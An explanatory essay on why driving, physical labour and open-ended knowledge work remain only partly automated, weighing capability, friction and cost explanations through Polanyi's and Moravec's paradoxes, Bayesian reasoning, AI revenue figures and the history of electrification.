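# Why driving, physical work and open-ended reasoning are not yet fully automated, and what this shows about machine capability

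## What it means to automate an open-ended task

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history it has meant repetitive work, such as weaving cloth or stamping car doors, in places that engineers laid out for the machine. Machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has since extended automation to images, speech and text. The large language models behind today's chatbots write software and draft legal documents. But people still do most of the world's driving and most of the repair, cleaning and care work in ordinary buildings, and analysts and lawyers still run their projects from start to finish.

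The incentive to change this is large. Wages make up much of the price of a taxi ride or a plumber's visit, and the top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, as Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*. In response, investors put $16 billion into Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in February 2026, and Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

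As of December 2026, driving, physical work and open-ended reasoning are each only partly automated. Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But the company serves only 15 US cities, and in November it stopped taking passengers on freeways. Robots do fixed jobs in factories and warehouses, and developers are testing them in unfamiliar homes, but nobody sells one that can do all of a handyman's work in a house it has never entered. Language models match professionals on many well-specified pieces of office work, but no firm can buy one that does all of an analyst's work without supervision.

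### Tasks, jobs and general machines

A task is a piece of work with a result, while a job is a bundle of tasks together with the responsibility for choosing among them, noticing what else needs doing and answering for the outcome. A household dishwasher automates the task of washing dishes, and does it well, but somebody still has the job of clearing the kitchen. That person has to scrape the plates, keep the cast-iron pan out of the machine, load and empty the racks, and wipe the table.

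A robot that could clear any kitchen would have to find its way around a room it had never seen, tell a bowl of leftovers from a bowl of scraps, work out where the family keeps its colander, deal with a cracked glass, and stop when the place was clean enough for the people who live there. Clearing kitchens is an open-ended task, meaning work whose situations, goals or acceptable results nobody can list in advance. A general machine version of that work is a single system that can do it across the range of settings a competent person handles, without being rebuilt for each one. A competent person here is someone who can walk into a neighbour's kitchen and clear it, so the robot need not match the best kitchen porter. It would need what engineers call generalisation, which is success in situations that differ from those the system met in training.

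Machines can also do well-defined parts of office work. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of tasks that experienced professionals wrote and that take about seven hours on average. Tawil reports that in March 2026 expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than human answers 83 percent of the time. That is a high score, but the professionals had already decided what each task was and written it down, which is a good part of an analyst's job.

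Assistance also differs from replacement, because a worker who gets help is still doing the job. Tawil cites an estimate that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers, counting software that developers would probably build around it. A machine replaces a worker only if the work still comes out right without that person. A dishwasher doesn't meet this standard, because someone has to empty and refill it after each load.

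Employment figures are a poor substitute for that test. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The shop has three fewer jobs, but no machine does what a cashier did, because customers now scan their own shopping. Tawil's survey also includes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which single employees with AI help matched teams without it on product-innovation problems. A firm could cut staff because of that result without having a system that can do the work alone.

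### Polanyi's paradox

A dishwasher washes plates better than a person does, but it is far from being able to clear the table. One older explanation comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how they do it. They learned the skill through practice and use it without being aware of its steps.

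The economist David Autor built a theory of automation on this remark in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A programmer has to write down the steps a computer will follow. Computers therefore took over work whose steps people could state, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, and left work that rests on tacit skill, such as judging which leftovers are worth keeping. Autor argued that jobs at both ends of the pay scale depend on tacit skill, whether for persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room, which helps to explain why computers did the most damage to jobs in the middle.

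Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. One is to simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough. A dishwasher, for example, is a sealed box with fixed racks, and a person deals with everything awkward before it starts. The other is to use machine learning, so that nobody has to state the rule. To build a system that recognises dirty plates, engineers collect thousands of photographs of plates, each labelled clean or dirty. A program with millions of adjustable numbers predicts the labels, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The trained program can recognise dirty plates even though its makers may be no better able than before to describe what dirt looks like.

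This has weakened Polanyi's paradox a great deal. A task that depends on tacit knowledge is no longer necessarily beyond machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not trace the outline of each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). They later began to produce fluent language.

Instead of rules, machine learning needs examples or a way to score attempts, and the supply of examples is uneven. People have left an enormous written record of prose and computer code, but hardly any record of how hard a hand should squeeze a wet wine glass, so robot developers are having to create one. A photograph from September 2025 that accompanies Tawil's paper shows humanoid robots copying technicians at a data-collection site in Shaoxing, China. Examples of some tacit knowledge are even scarcer, because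 the knowledge exists in only one household or firm and nobody has had a reason to write it down.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. This pattern, in which things that are easy for people are hard for machines and the reverse, is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so it is less refined in humans and easier for machines to match.

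Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, tried to make the argument more exact. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, their settings would take up 100 terabytes. The human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes, which is too little to store them, so evolution can shape the brain's layout and its way of learning, but a person has to learn the rest during life. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion seconds before the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation and far more data. He reasons that where people still do better, they must have better learning algorithms, and that evolution will have found those for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction.

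The second condition explains an exception to Moravec's account. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Erdil argues that communicating well gave an animal little advantage when its companions communicated badly, so selection for the skill was weak.

Erdil also explains why the pattern surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by the gap between ordinary performers and the best ones. Mathematics looks harder than stacking plates because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while nobody is ten times better than average at stacking plates. If Erdil is right, a narrow gap suggests that evolution has already refined the skill thoroughly, and it roughly indicates that machines will master the skill late. In December 2024 he expected software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics to be automated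 before plumbing, car repair and surgery. In April 2026, Tawil still listed construction and food service among the work that was probably safe for the time being, while reporting that top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have automated almost all of their coding. The order has held so far, which modestly supports Erdil's evolutionary theory.

The theory is partly circular. One of Erdil's reasons for thinking that evolution kept finding better designs for the old skills is that current machines do badly at some of them, and he concedes that this is not decisive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes much further. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he considers the paradox "neither true nor useful" and thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than any fact. Selective attention alone could make the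 paradox look like a law, because few people remark on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hopeless for both, which leaves only the mismatches. This objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that how easy a job feels to a person is poor evidence of how easy it will be to automate.

### Five reasons why automation may be slow

Both paradoxes concern what machines can do, but a task may also remain unautomated for reasons unrelated to machines' abilities. The forum writer Lizka groups the possible reasons into five categories in *Lizka's Shortform*.

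The simplest case is raw performance, where someone wants a system to do a task and today's systems cannot. Lizka's example is a detective novel that stays consistent throughout. She also includes here what she calls interface mismatch, as when a model could summarise some material but cannot read the diagram it arrives in. A kitchen robot that washes dishes well but cannot open a childproof cupboard would have the same problem.

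The next obstacle is verification and trust. The system may be able to do the task, but the user cannot easily check the result or rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a manager asks for the most surprising and important points in a mass of data. To check the selection, the manager would have to go through the data. The verification cost is the time and money this checking takes. It depends heavily on the system's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds at work it can do, and how rare and how bad its failures are. It is easy to see whether a robot has cleaned the plates, but much harder to establish whether it will one day leave a tea towel on a lit burner.

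Some buyers specifically want a human to do the work. Lizka would pay more to hear the cellist Yo-Yo Ma than to hear a robot, and she suggests that a therapist's clients do their exercises partly because they know a person is waiting to hear about it. Few people care whether a human washes their dishes, which is one reason the kitchen is a useful test case.

Adoption lag occurs when people keep doing work that a machine could do and that nobody objects to a machine doing. Lizka's example is medical research that stays manual because the institutions that could automate it have not got round to it. LSE researchers who studied hundreds of deployments of earlier automation software around 2020 attributed about 75 percent of the difficulties and delays to organisation and management, and the rest to technology. They also estimated that a new technology takes between eight and 26 years to reach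 90 percent adoption. Those deployments came before the current language models, so the 75 percent share may well be different now.

Finally, a society may deliberately protect human work. A profession might persuade a legislature to require a human lawyer, teacher or driver even where a machine could clearly do the job well enough.

Lizka warns that the lines between these headings are fuzzy, and that trouble with verification can slow adoption or serve as a justification for protection. Waymo's freeway ban illustrates this. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The barrier is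 legal, but repeated performance failures caused it, and lifting it depends on verification, because Waymo must first show the department that it has corrected the fault. Waymo maintains that its cars crash far less than human drivers do, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The ban could therefore be counted as evidence that the law is holding back a working machine or that the machine does not yet work, depending on whether one is counting legal obstacles or failures.

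If nobody sells a machine for some kind of work, we can conclude that nobody can build one only where the other explanations are weak. Lizka worries that people think almost entirely about raw performance, with a little allowance for slow diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and the economy. This habit encourages them to reason too quickly that since a general machine would earn a fortune and nobody sells one, nobody can build one. In a private kitchen, the other explanations are mostly weak, because no licensing board governs the washing-up and a household can buy a robot without reorganising a department. The absence of a general kitchen robot is therefore better evidence of missing ability than the absence of a robot judge.

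It is still not proof, because Lizka's list does not include price. Very few people would buy a robot that cost as much as their house, even if it could clear any kitchen perfectly.

There are broadly three explanations for why some work is not yet fully automated. The capability view is that machines mainly lack abilities the work requires. The friction view is that law, habit and organisation delay the use of machines that could already do the work. The cost view is that full automation is often possible but worth less than it costs. A person can hold different views about different jobs. Unreliable machines give some support to all three views, since a rare failure can be treated as a missing ability, a reason for a regulator to hold back, or a source of checking costs.

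## The case that the gaps show missing capability

The capability view rests largely on an argument from incentives:

1. A machine that could do a certain kind of work as well as a competent person would be hugely profitable.
2. Firms pursue profits of that size, so they would use such a machine if it existed.
3. People still do the work.
4. Therefore no machine is able to do it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Few people would dispute the third premise for plumbing or most of the world's driving. Supporters of the cost view reject the first, and supporters of the friction view reject the second.

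The argument above can go wrong when applied to people. *Immigration policy that could slow AI* quotes the development economist Lant Pritchett, who wrote in 2023 that long-haul truck drivers in the United States had a median wage of $23 an hour, while truck drivers in the developing world made around $4. American haulage firms would profit from hiring those foreign drivers, but immigration law prevents it. The argument would wrongly imply that the drivers can't drive trucks, though they already do so for a living.

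Pritchett complained that this law pushes firms to replace people with machines. The law strengthens the first premise for American trucking, because a driverless truck there competes with a driver who costs $23 an hour rather than $4. Where labour is cheap, the premise is weaker. The essay *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* points out that the world already has billions of general intelligences, namely people, and most will work for less than $2 an hour. The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts the premise even for rich countries. He argues that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will have more valuable uses (Fortune, 2026).

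### Hiring a machine

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) defends the second premise in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that "economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. He is responding to people in the AI industry, who often say that firms outside programming have made little use of AI because any technology takes a long time to spread. OpenAI calls the gap between what its tools can do and how people typically use them a capability overhang, and Patel in effect denies that this gap is large.

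Patel asks the reader to imagine an AI that really was like a human worker on a server. A new employee needs weeks or months to learn how a firm operates, but the AI could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because a bad hire is expensive and hard to spot in advance. Patel compares it to a lemons market, such as the one for used cars, where buyers struggle to tell good from bad. With AI, a firm could vet one copy and then run as many more as it wanted. Firms already hire people despite these difficulties, so Patel expects they would take on such AI workers much faster.

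This is a good reply to anyone who blames slow adoption on training and recruitment, but it has some weaknesses. If the vetted copy has a hidden fault, every other copy has it too, whereas a bad employee is only one person. In the Alignment Forum discussion of an essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, one participant pointed out that more copies also need more chips and electricity. Byrnes replied that producers would soon find ways round any shortage. The blogger daveshap, in *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, objects that industry is not waiting for a "drop in" worker. That may be true of firms' current plans, but they would presumably still hire such a worker if it were good and cheap.

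A bigger limitation is that Patel's argument concerns a machine with all of a worker's abilities, including the ability to learn on the job, which he considers the main thing missing. Such a machine could overcome most of the obstacles to its own adoption. A model cannot do that if it needs somebody to find the right files and explain what the client wants before it can write an excellent report, and a firm might take years to reorganise around it. Patel therefore has a strong case that nobody has built a complete artificial office worker, but a weaker one that firms already get most of the value from incomplete ones.

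### The comparison with immigrants

Patel borrows a second argument from Byrnes, who asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" enter the economy immediately. They find out where they can be useful and start work, without anyone redesigning an industry to make room for them. Byrnes says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the same. His definition of AGI, in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), requires a system that can, without supervision, found and run companies, learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He says no such system exists yet.

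The history of technology suggests a much slower pace. Crawford (2024), in *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)*, traces the spread of steam engines from Thomas Newcomen's of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, ships and locomotives took about a hundred, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. One reader replied that decades is a sensible estimate if AI is like a new technology, but that the right estimate is years, months or even weeks if AI is like an educated and enterprising immigrant.

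Crawford's history partly supports the capability view. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. Horses remained in use because the engine could not yet do their work. His example of the electric motor better illustrates friction. Motors worked in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factories, because owners had to replace one central power shaft with a separate motor for each machine and then rearrange the building.

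The word "immediately" also leaves out legal and practical delays. In the United States, even simple immigration paperwork can take years, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025). Once she has completed it, an immigrant has the legal standing to sign a contract and hold a professional licence, and if she does something terrible, her employer can sack her and a court can punish her. An AI system has no such standing, so a person or a firm has to answer for what it does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, predicts that human work will shift towards monitoring and verifying what machines do. If that is right, a firm may need to find and train people to check the work before it can safely hand it over, even to a very capable machine.

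Another reader of Crawford's essay doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within months, and pointed out that very few get a managing director's job at JP Morgan soon after arriving. But Byrnes was talking about highly skilled people, and the wage data mostly support him. *Earnings Gap Dynamics Between Highly Educated Immigrants and US-Born counterparts* reports that immigrants in information technology earned 5 percent more than US-born workers after one year. Across all fields, highly educated people who came on temporary work visas or as dependants earned about as much as natives, and those who came on immigrant visas earned more for at least 15 years. These workers seem to do well once admitted, and the slow part is getting permission. The analogy therefore gives people who dismiss friction the least support for jobs that require permission, and the most for jobs that don't, such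 as preparing a company's internal spreadsheets.

### A test with Bayes' rule

Friction can delay even a very profitable machine, so the argument from incentives is better treated as evidence than as proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to work out how strong that evidence is.

Let C stand for the claim that a capable machine exists, and N for the observation that people still do the work. Suppose that someone starts with even odds, so that the probability of C is ½. If no machine is capable, the work will almost certainly not be automated, so the probability of N in that case is about 1. If a machine is capable, let f be the chance that frictions alone would have prevented automation so far. The probability that a capable machine exists, given that people still do the work, is then

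P(C | N) = (f × ½) / (f × ½ + 1 × ½) = f / (1 + f).

If f is 0.1, meaning that frictions had a one-in-ten chance of holding back a capable machine until now, the probability that the machine is capable falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If f is 0.8, it falls only to 44 percent, so the absence of automation is very weak evidence against capability. Patel and his opponents can agree that an office is unautomated and still disagree, mainly about f.

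The odds after the observation equal the starting odds multiplied by f, so the starting odds matter too. Someone who is 80 percent confident, based on test results, that a model can do a job has starting odds of 4 to 1. If f is 0.1, those odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29 percent, which is a big drop but well short of a refutation. If f is 0.8, that person is still 76 percent confident.

The value of f also depends on how long the ability has existed. When a capable machine first appears, nobody has had time to buy it, so f is close to 1. As years pass, friction is less likely to have stopped everyone, because some firm may have found the money, rewritten its procedures or persuaded a regulator. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 30 percent chance that some firm overcomes the friction. Then f is 0.7 after one year, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 after two, and continues to fall by 30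 percent each year.

| Years since the ability arrived | f | Probability that a capable machine exists, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% |

The time firms have had to adopt a model starts when that model is released, not when chatbots became popular in late 2022. Four years without replacing analysts is therefore good evidence against the models of 2022, but very little evidence against a model released last month. The difference is large when abilities change quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, records that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. If some office skill improved as much over the same months, most firms have barely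 had time to try it.

However, automation can begin with a single firm. The LSE estimate covers the time to 90 percent adoption, whereas f concerns the first firms to adopt. If 100 firms could each profit from the machine, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being too slow or too cautious to use it this year, the chance that none would use it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. But a ban or an insurance rule stops all 100 at once, so the absence of automation is then much weaker evidence that the machine lacks the ability.

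The formula also leaves out cost. Suppose f is 0.1, but there is also a 50 percent chance that a machine able to do the work would be too expensive to use. The chance of seeing no automation despite a capable machine is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the probability of capability rises from 9 to 35 percent.

### Revenue as a yardstick

Patel suggests using AI companies' revenue to measure the missing capability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that if AI models could do their jobs, customers would be spending trillions on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. In December 2025 he estimated that the companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low, or about a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, and attributed the shortfall to the models' limited abilities. Other forecasters use revenue in a similar way. *Q2.5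 2026 timelines update* (2026) treats it as one of two promising indicators of when AI will be able to automate coding.

Patel's figure was too pessimistic even when he wrote it. If the wages are rounded to $30 trillion, his ten-thousandth would be $3 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $30 billion at the start of 2026, which is a thousandth of the wages. Todd counts $100 billion for the same two companies by July, or one part in 300. The gap therefore shrank from three orders of magnitude to about two and a half in about seven months.

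Few people predicted this. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion only by the end of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive assumptions, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of the year, $225 billion, may turn out too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Some forecasts have also been accurate. In a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the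 result was 40.7 percent.

Patel was among those who expected too little of AI. He predicted that by 2030 models would "start earning 100s of billions in revenue" but would not have automated all knowledge work. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, so his revenue forecast has nearly come true more than three years early. His forecast about knowledge work looks right so far, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. Patel also wrote that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. If revenue measures usefulness, as he assumes, models had become useful faster by 2026 than he expected.

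*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates and concludes that firms must earn an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year from AI by 2030 to justify their spending on it. That is far more than Patel forecast, and five to six times what they earn from AI now. Revenue on that scale would meet Patel's test for models that can do much of a knowledge worker's job.

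A more basic problem with this yardstick is that revenue depends on price. If several companies sold a machine that could do all knowledge work, competition would push its price far below a human wage. At a hundredth of the present wage bill, the machine would bring in $300 billion a year for the same amount of work, only three times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. Buyers would probably order much more work at that price, which would raise the figure, but the gap between AI revenue and human wages still wouldn't directly measure a gap in ability. Revenue can also overstate ability, because customers pay for AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. *The Wire* also cites a study in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all of it.

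Slow diffusion accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if the models stop improving. They think that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry without any further progress. Diffusion alone would then more than triple revenue. That is a substantial effect for a lag that Patel calls an excuse, but it is much smaller than the 300-fold gap.

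The speed of the growth is more useful evidence than its level, because it gives some indication of f. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, programs that write and test software over many steps, crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If they are right about the cause, friction held back adoption in programming for only months after the ability arrived. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) contains a related point about language models in general, which had reached roughly 800 million to one billion weekly users. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, whereas adopting electricity required new factories.

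This evidence supports Patel's view, at least for work that resembles programming. Programmers need no licence, they like new tools, and they can often check code by running it. If AI could do the whole of another job with those features but still wasn't doing it a year later, it would be hard to explain the delay by friction in adoption. The speed of adoption in programming is much weaker evidence about hospitals or courts.

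### What one missing ability can hide

Even where f is low, the argument from incentives shows only that some capability is missing, not how much. If a job requires ten abilities, a machine with nine of them and a machine with none will both leave a person in the job.

Patel says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he concluded that there was more to intelligence and labour than he had realised. He expects that by 2030 models will have gained the abilities he now thinks are missing, and will again turn out to need others. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from repeated surprise, but the list of missing abilities could still be quite short.

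Patel also suggests why the last steps might matter so much. The best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, while copies of one model are all about equally good. A model that matches the median worker will therefore add less than people expect, but one that matches the best could have an explosive effect. If so, a profession could go for years without much automation and then change very quickly.

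Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In the discussion of Crawford's essay, the owner of Gwern.net describes looking for artists to draw dropcaps, the large decorated letters that open a chapter. He expected to spend thousands of dollars and several months on a good set. Early image generators were not good enough, so he kept looking. When Midjourney and DALL-E became good enough, he gave up the search that same night.

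## The case that law, habit and organisation hold back machines that work

The owner of Gwern.net could drop his search for an artist overnight because he worked alone and an ugly initial would harm nobody. A hospital that wants software to read its X-rays has to satisfy a regulator, an insurer and its own doctors, and a mistake could kill someone. Supporters of the friction view think a lot of valuable work is like the hospital's, so a machine may be good enough for years before anyone uses it.

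The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, which both took decades to change the economy. They expect AI to take decades too.

### From invention to diffusion

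Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a technology moves from the laboratory into the economy into stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is building products that use those methods. Diffusion begins when people and firms decide to use a product, and it may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages and identifies what slows each one.

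| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Turning a model into a product, and making it reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised products | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

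Friction, meaning obstacles to using a machine that already works, applies to the last two rows. At the innovation stage, the trouble is largely with the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore hold the friction view only partly. They write of a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough for anyone to depend on it, and they call this a major barrier to useful AI agents. In a later paper, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they and several co-authors urge developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged.

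Their account of driverless cars shows how caution can delay a machine's ability as well as its use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Driverless cars also improved through rounds of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round could be only a little bigger and harder than the last without endangering people.

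Organisations are sometimes right to be cautious about adopting a machine. Epic, which sells medical-records software, offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment. A hospital that declined to buy the tool would have looked slow to adopt new technology, but its patients would have been no worse off.

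In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the models improve very fast, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt this. Their forecast therefore has to be tested against figures on use rather than the abilities of new models. In August 2024, they note, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The rapid growth of coding agents since late 2025 is evidence against their forecast, at least in programming. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

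### Factories and electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor take a precedent from the economic historian Paul David. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), David asked why computers had spread widely without much visible effect on productivity. He argued that the dynamo, which generates electric power, had once been just as disappointing.

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. But according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Motors spread slowly because factory buildings were designed for steam, with belts carrying power from one central shaft to every machine. As the History News Network explains, owners therefore stacked the floors around the engine,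 and all the belts ran at the same speed.

Many factory owners first used electric motors to turn the existing shafts, with one motor for each group of machines. The layout stayed the same and the old engine often stood idle beside the new equipment, so the factory had more capital but not much more output. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that this saved energy, but the greater benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting surge in American manufacturing to the years after the First World War, nearly four decades after Edison's first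 power stations. They think changes in management and the labour market also contributed.

The history supports the friction view less than it first seems. An owner with a working steam plant had no good reason to scrap it, so thrift explains much of the delay in switching to electricity, which fits the cost view. Electric factories appeared first in industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where demand was booming and firms were putting up new buildings anyway.

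Although electrification spread slowly, some factories were using motors within a few years of the first power stations. If AI could already do all of an analyst's work, this precedent would explain why most banks had not reorganised around it, but not why nobody had. The best place to look for such a change is a new firm, which, like a factory built on an empty site, has no old routines to protect.

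### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this history into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology such as electricity or AI brings its benefits only after firms have invested in new procedures, training and reorganised data. National accounts record the wages of the people who do this work, but mostly do not count the results as investment.

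Suppose that an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle 10 claims a day. It moves 20 of them off claims for a year to rewrite its procedures and organise its files for an AI system. The other 80 settle 800 claims a day, so measured output per employee falls from 10 to 8, even though the firm has built something valuable. The following year all 100 work on claims and, with the new system, settle 1,500 a day, so measured output per employee rises to 15. That rise overstates the year's progress, because part of it comes from the previous year's uncounted work. On a graph, the dip and the climb look roughly like a letter J.

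Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that measured American productivity would have been 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 if the official figures had counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software.

The model gives a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that AI cannot do the work, but it is not evidence that AI can. If the insurer's system had turned out to be useless, the first year would have looked the same, with 20 clerks busy on the project and 200 fewer claims settled each day. Only a later rise in productivity would show that the system works, so anyone who appeals to the J-curve should be willing to say roughly when they expect that rise.

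### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual users. It defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how people ordinarily use them. To estimate it, OpenAI compared people on the same $20-a-month subscription, ChatGPT Plus, by counting their reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out an answer. A power user, defined as someone at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

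These figures show that some people use ChatGPT much more intensively than others, but not what the models could do for the rest. OpenAI admits in a footnote that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the tools' true limits. Tokens measure effort, and a model can use many of them on a problem and still get it wrong. The median subscriber also isn't necessarily missing anything, since someone who mostly wants help with recipes and emails has little use for long chains of reasoning.

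OpenAI's stronger evidence is that 19 percent of active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had never tried the data-analysis tool, which some of them would presumably find useful. But even OpenAI's success stories are about assistance. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch family doctor, has ChatGPT draft replies to her patients, which she checks and personalises. She estimates that this saves a third of her time. If every doctor did the same, the overhang would shrink a lot, but every clinic would still need a doctor.

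OpenAI also has an interest in the idea, because it implies that customers should use more of what OpenAI sells. The same document promotes OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who open it no more than twice a week and cannot think of a use for it on an ordinary day. He suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a strong demand.

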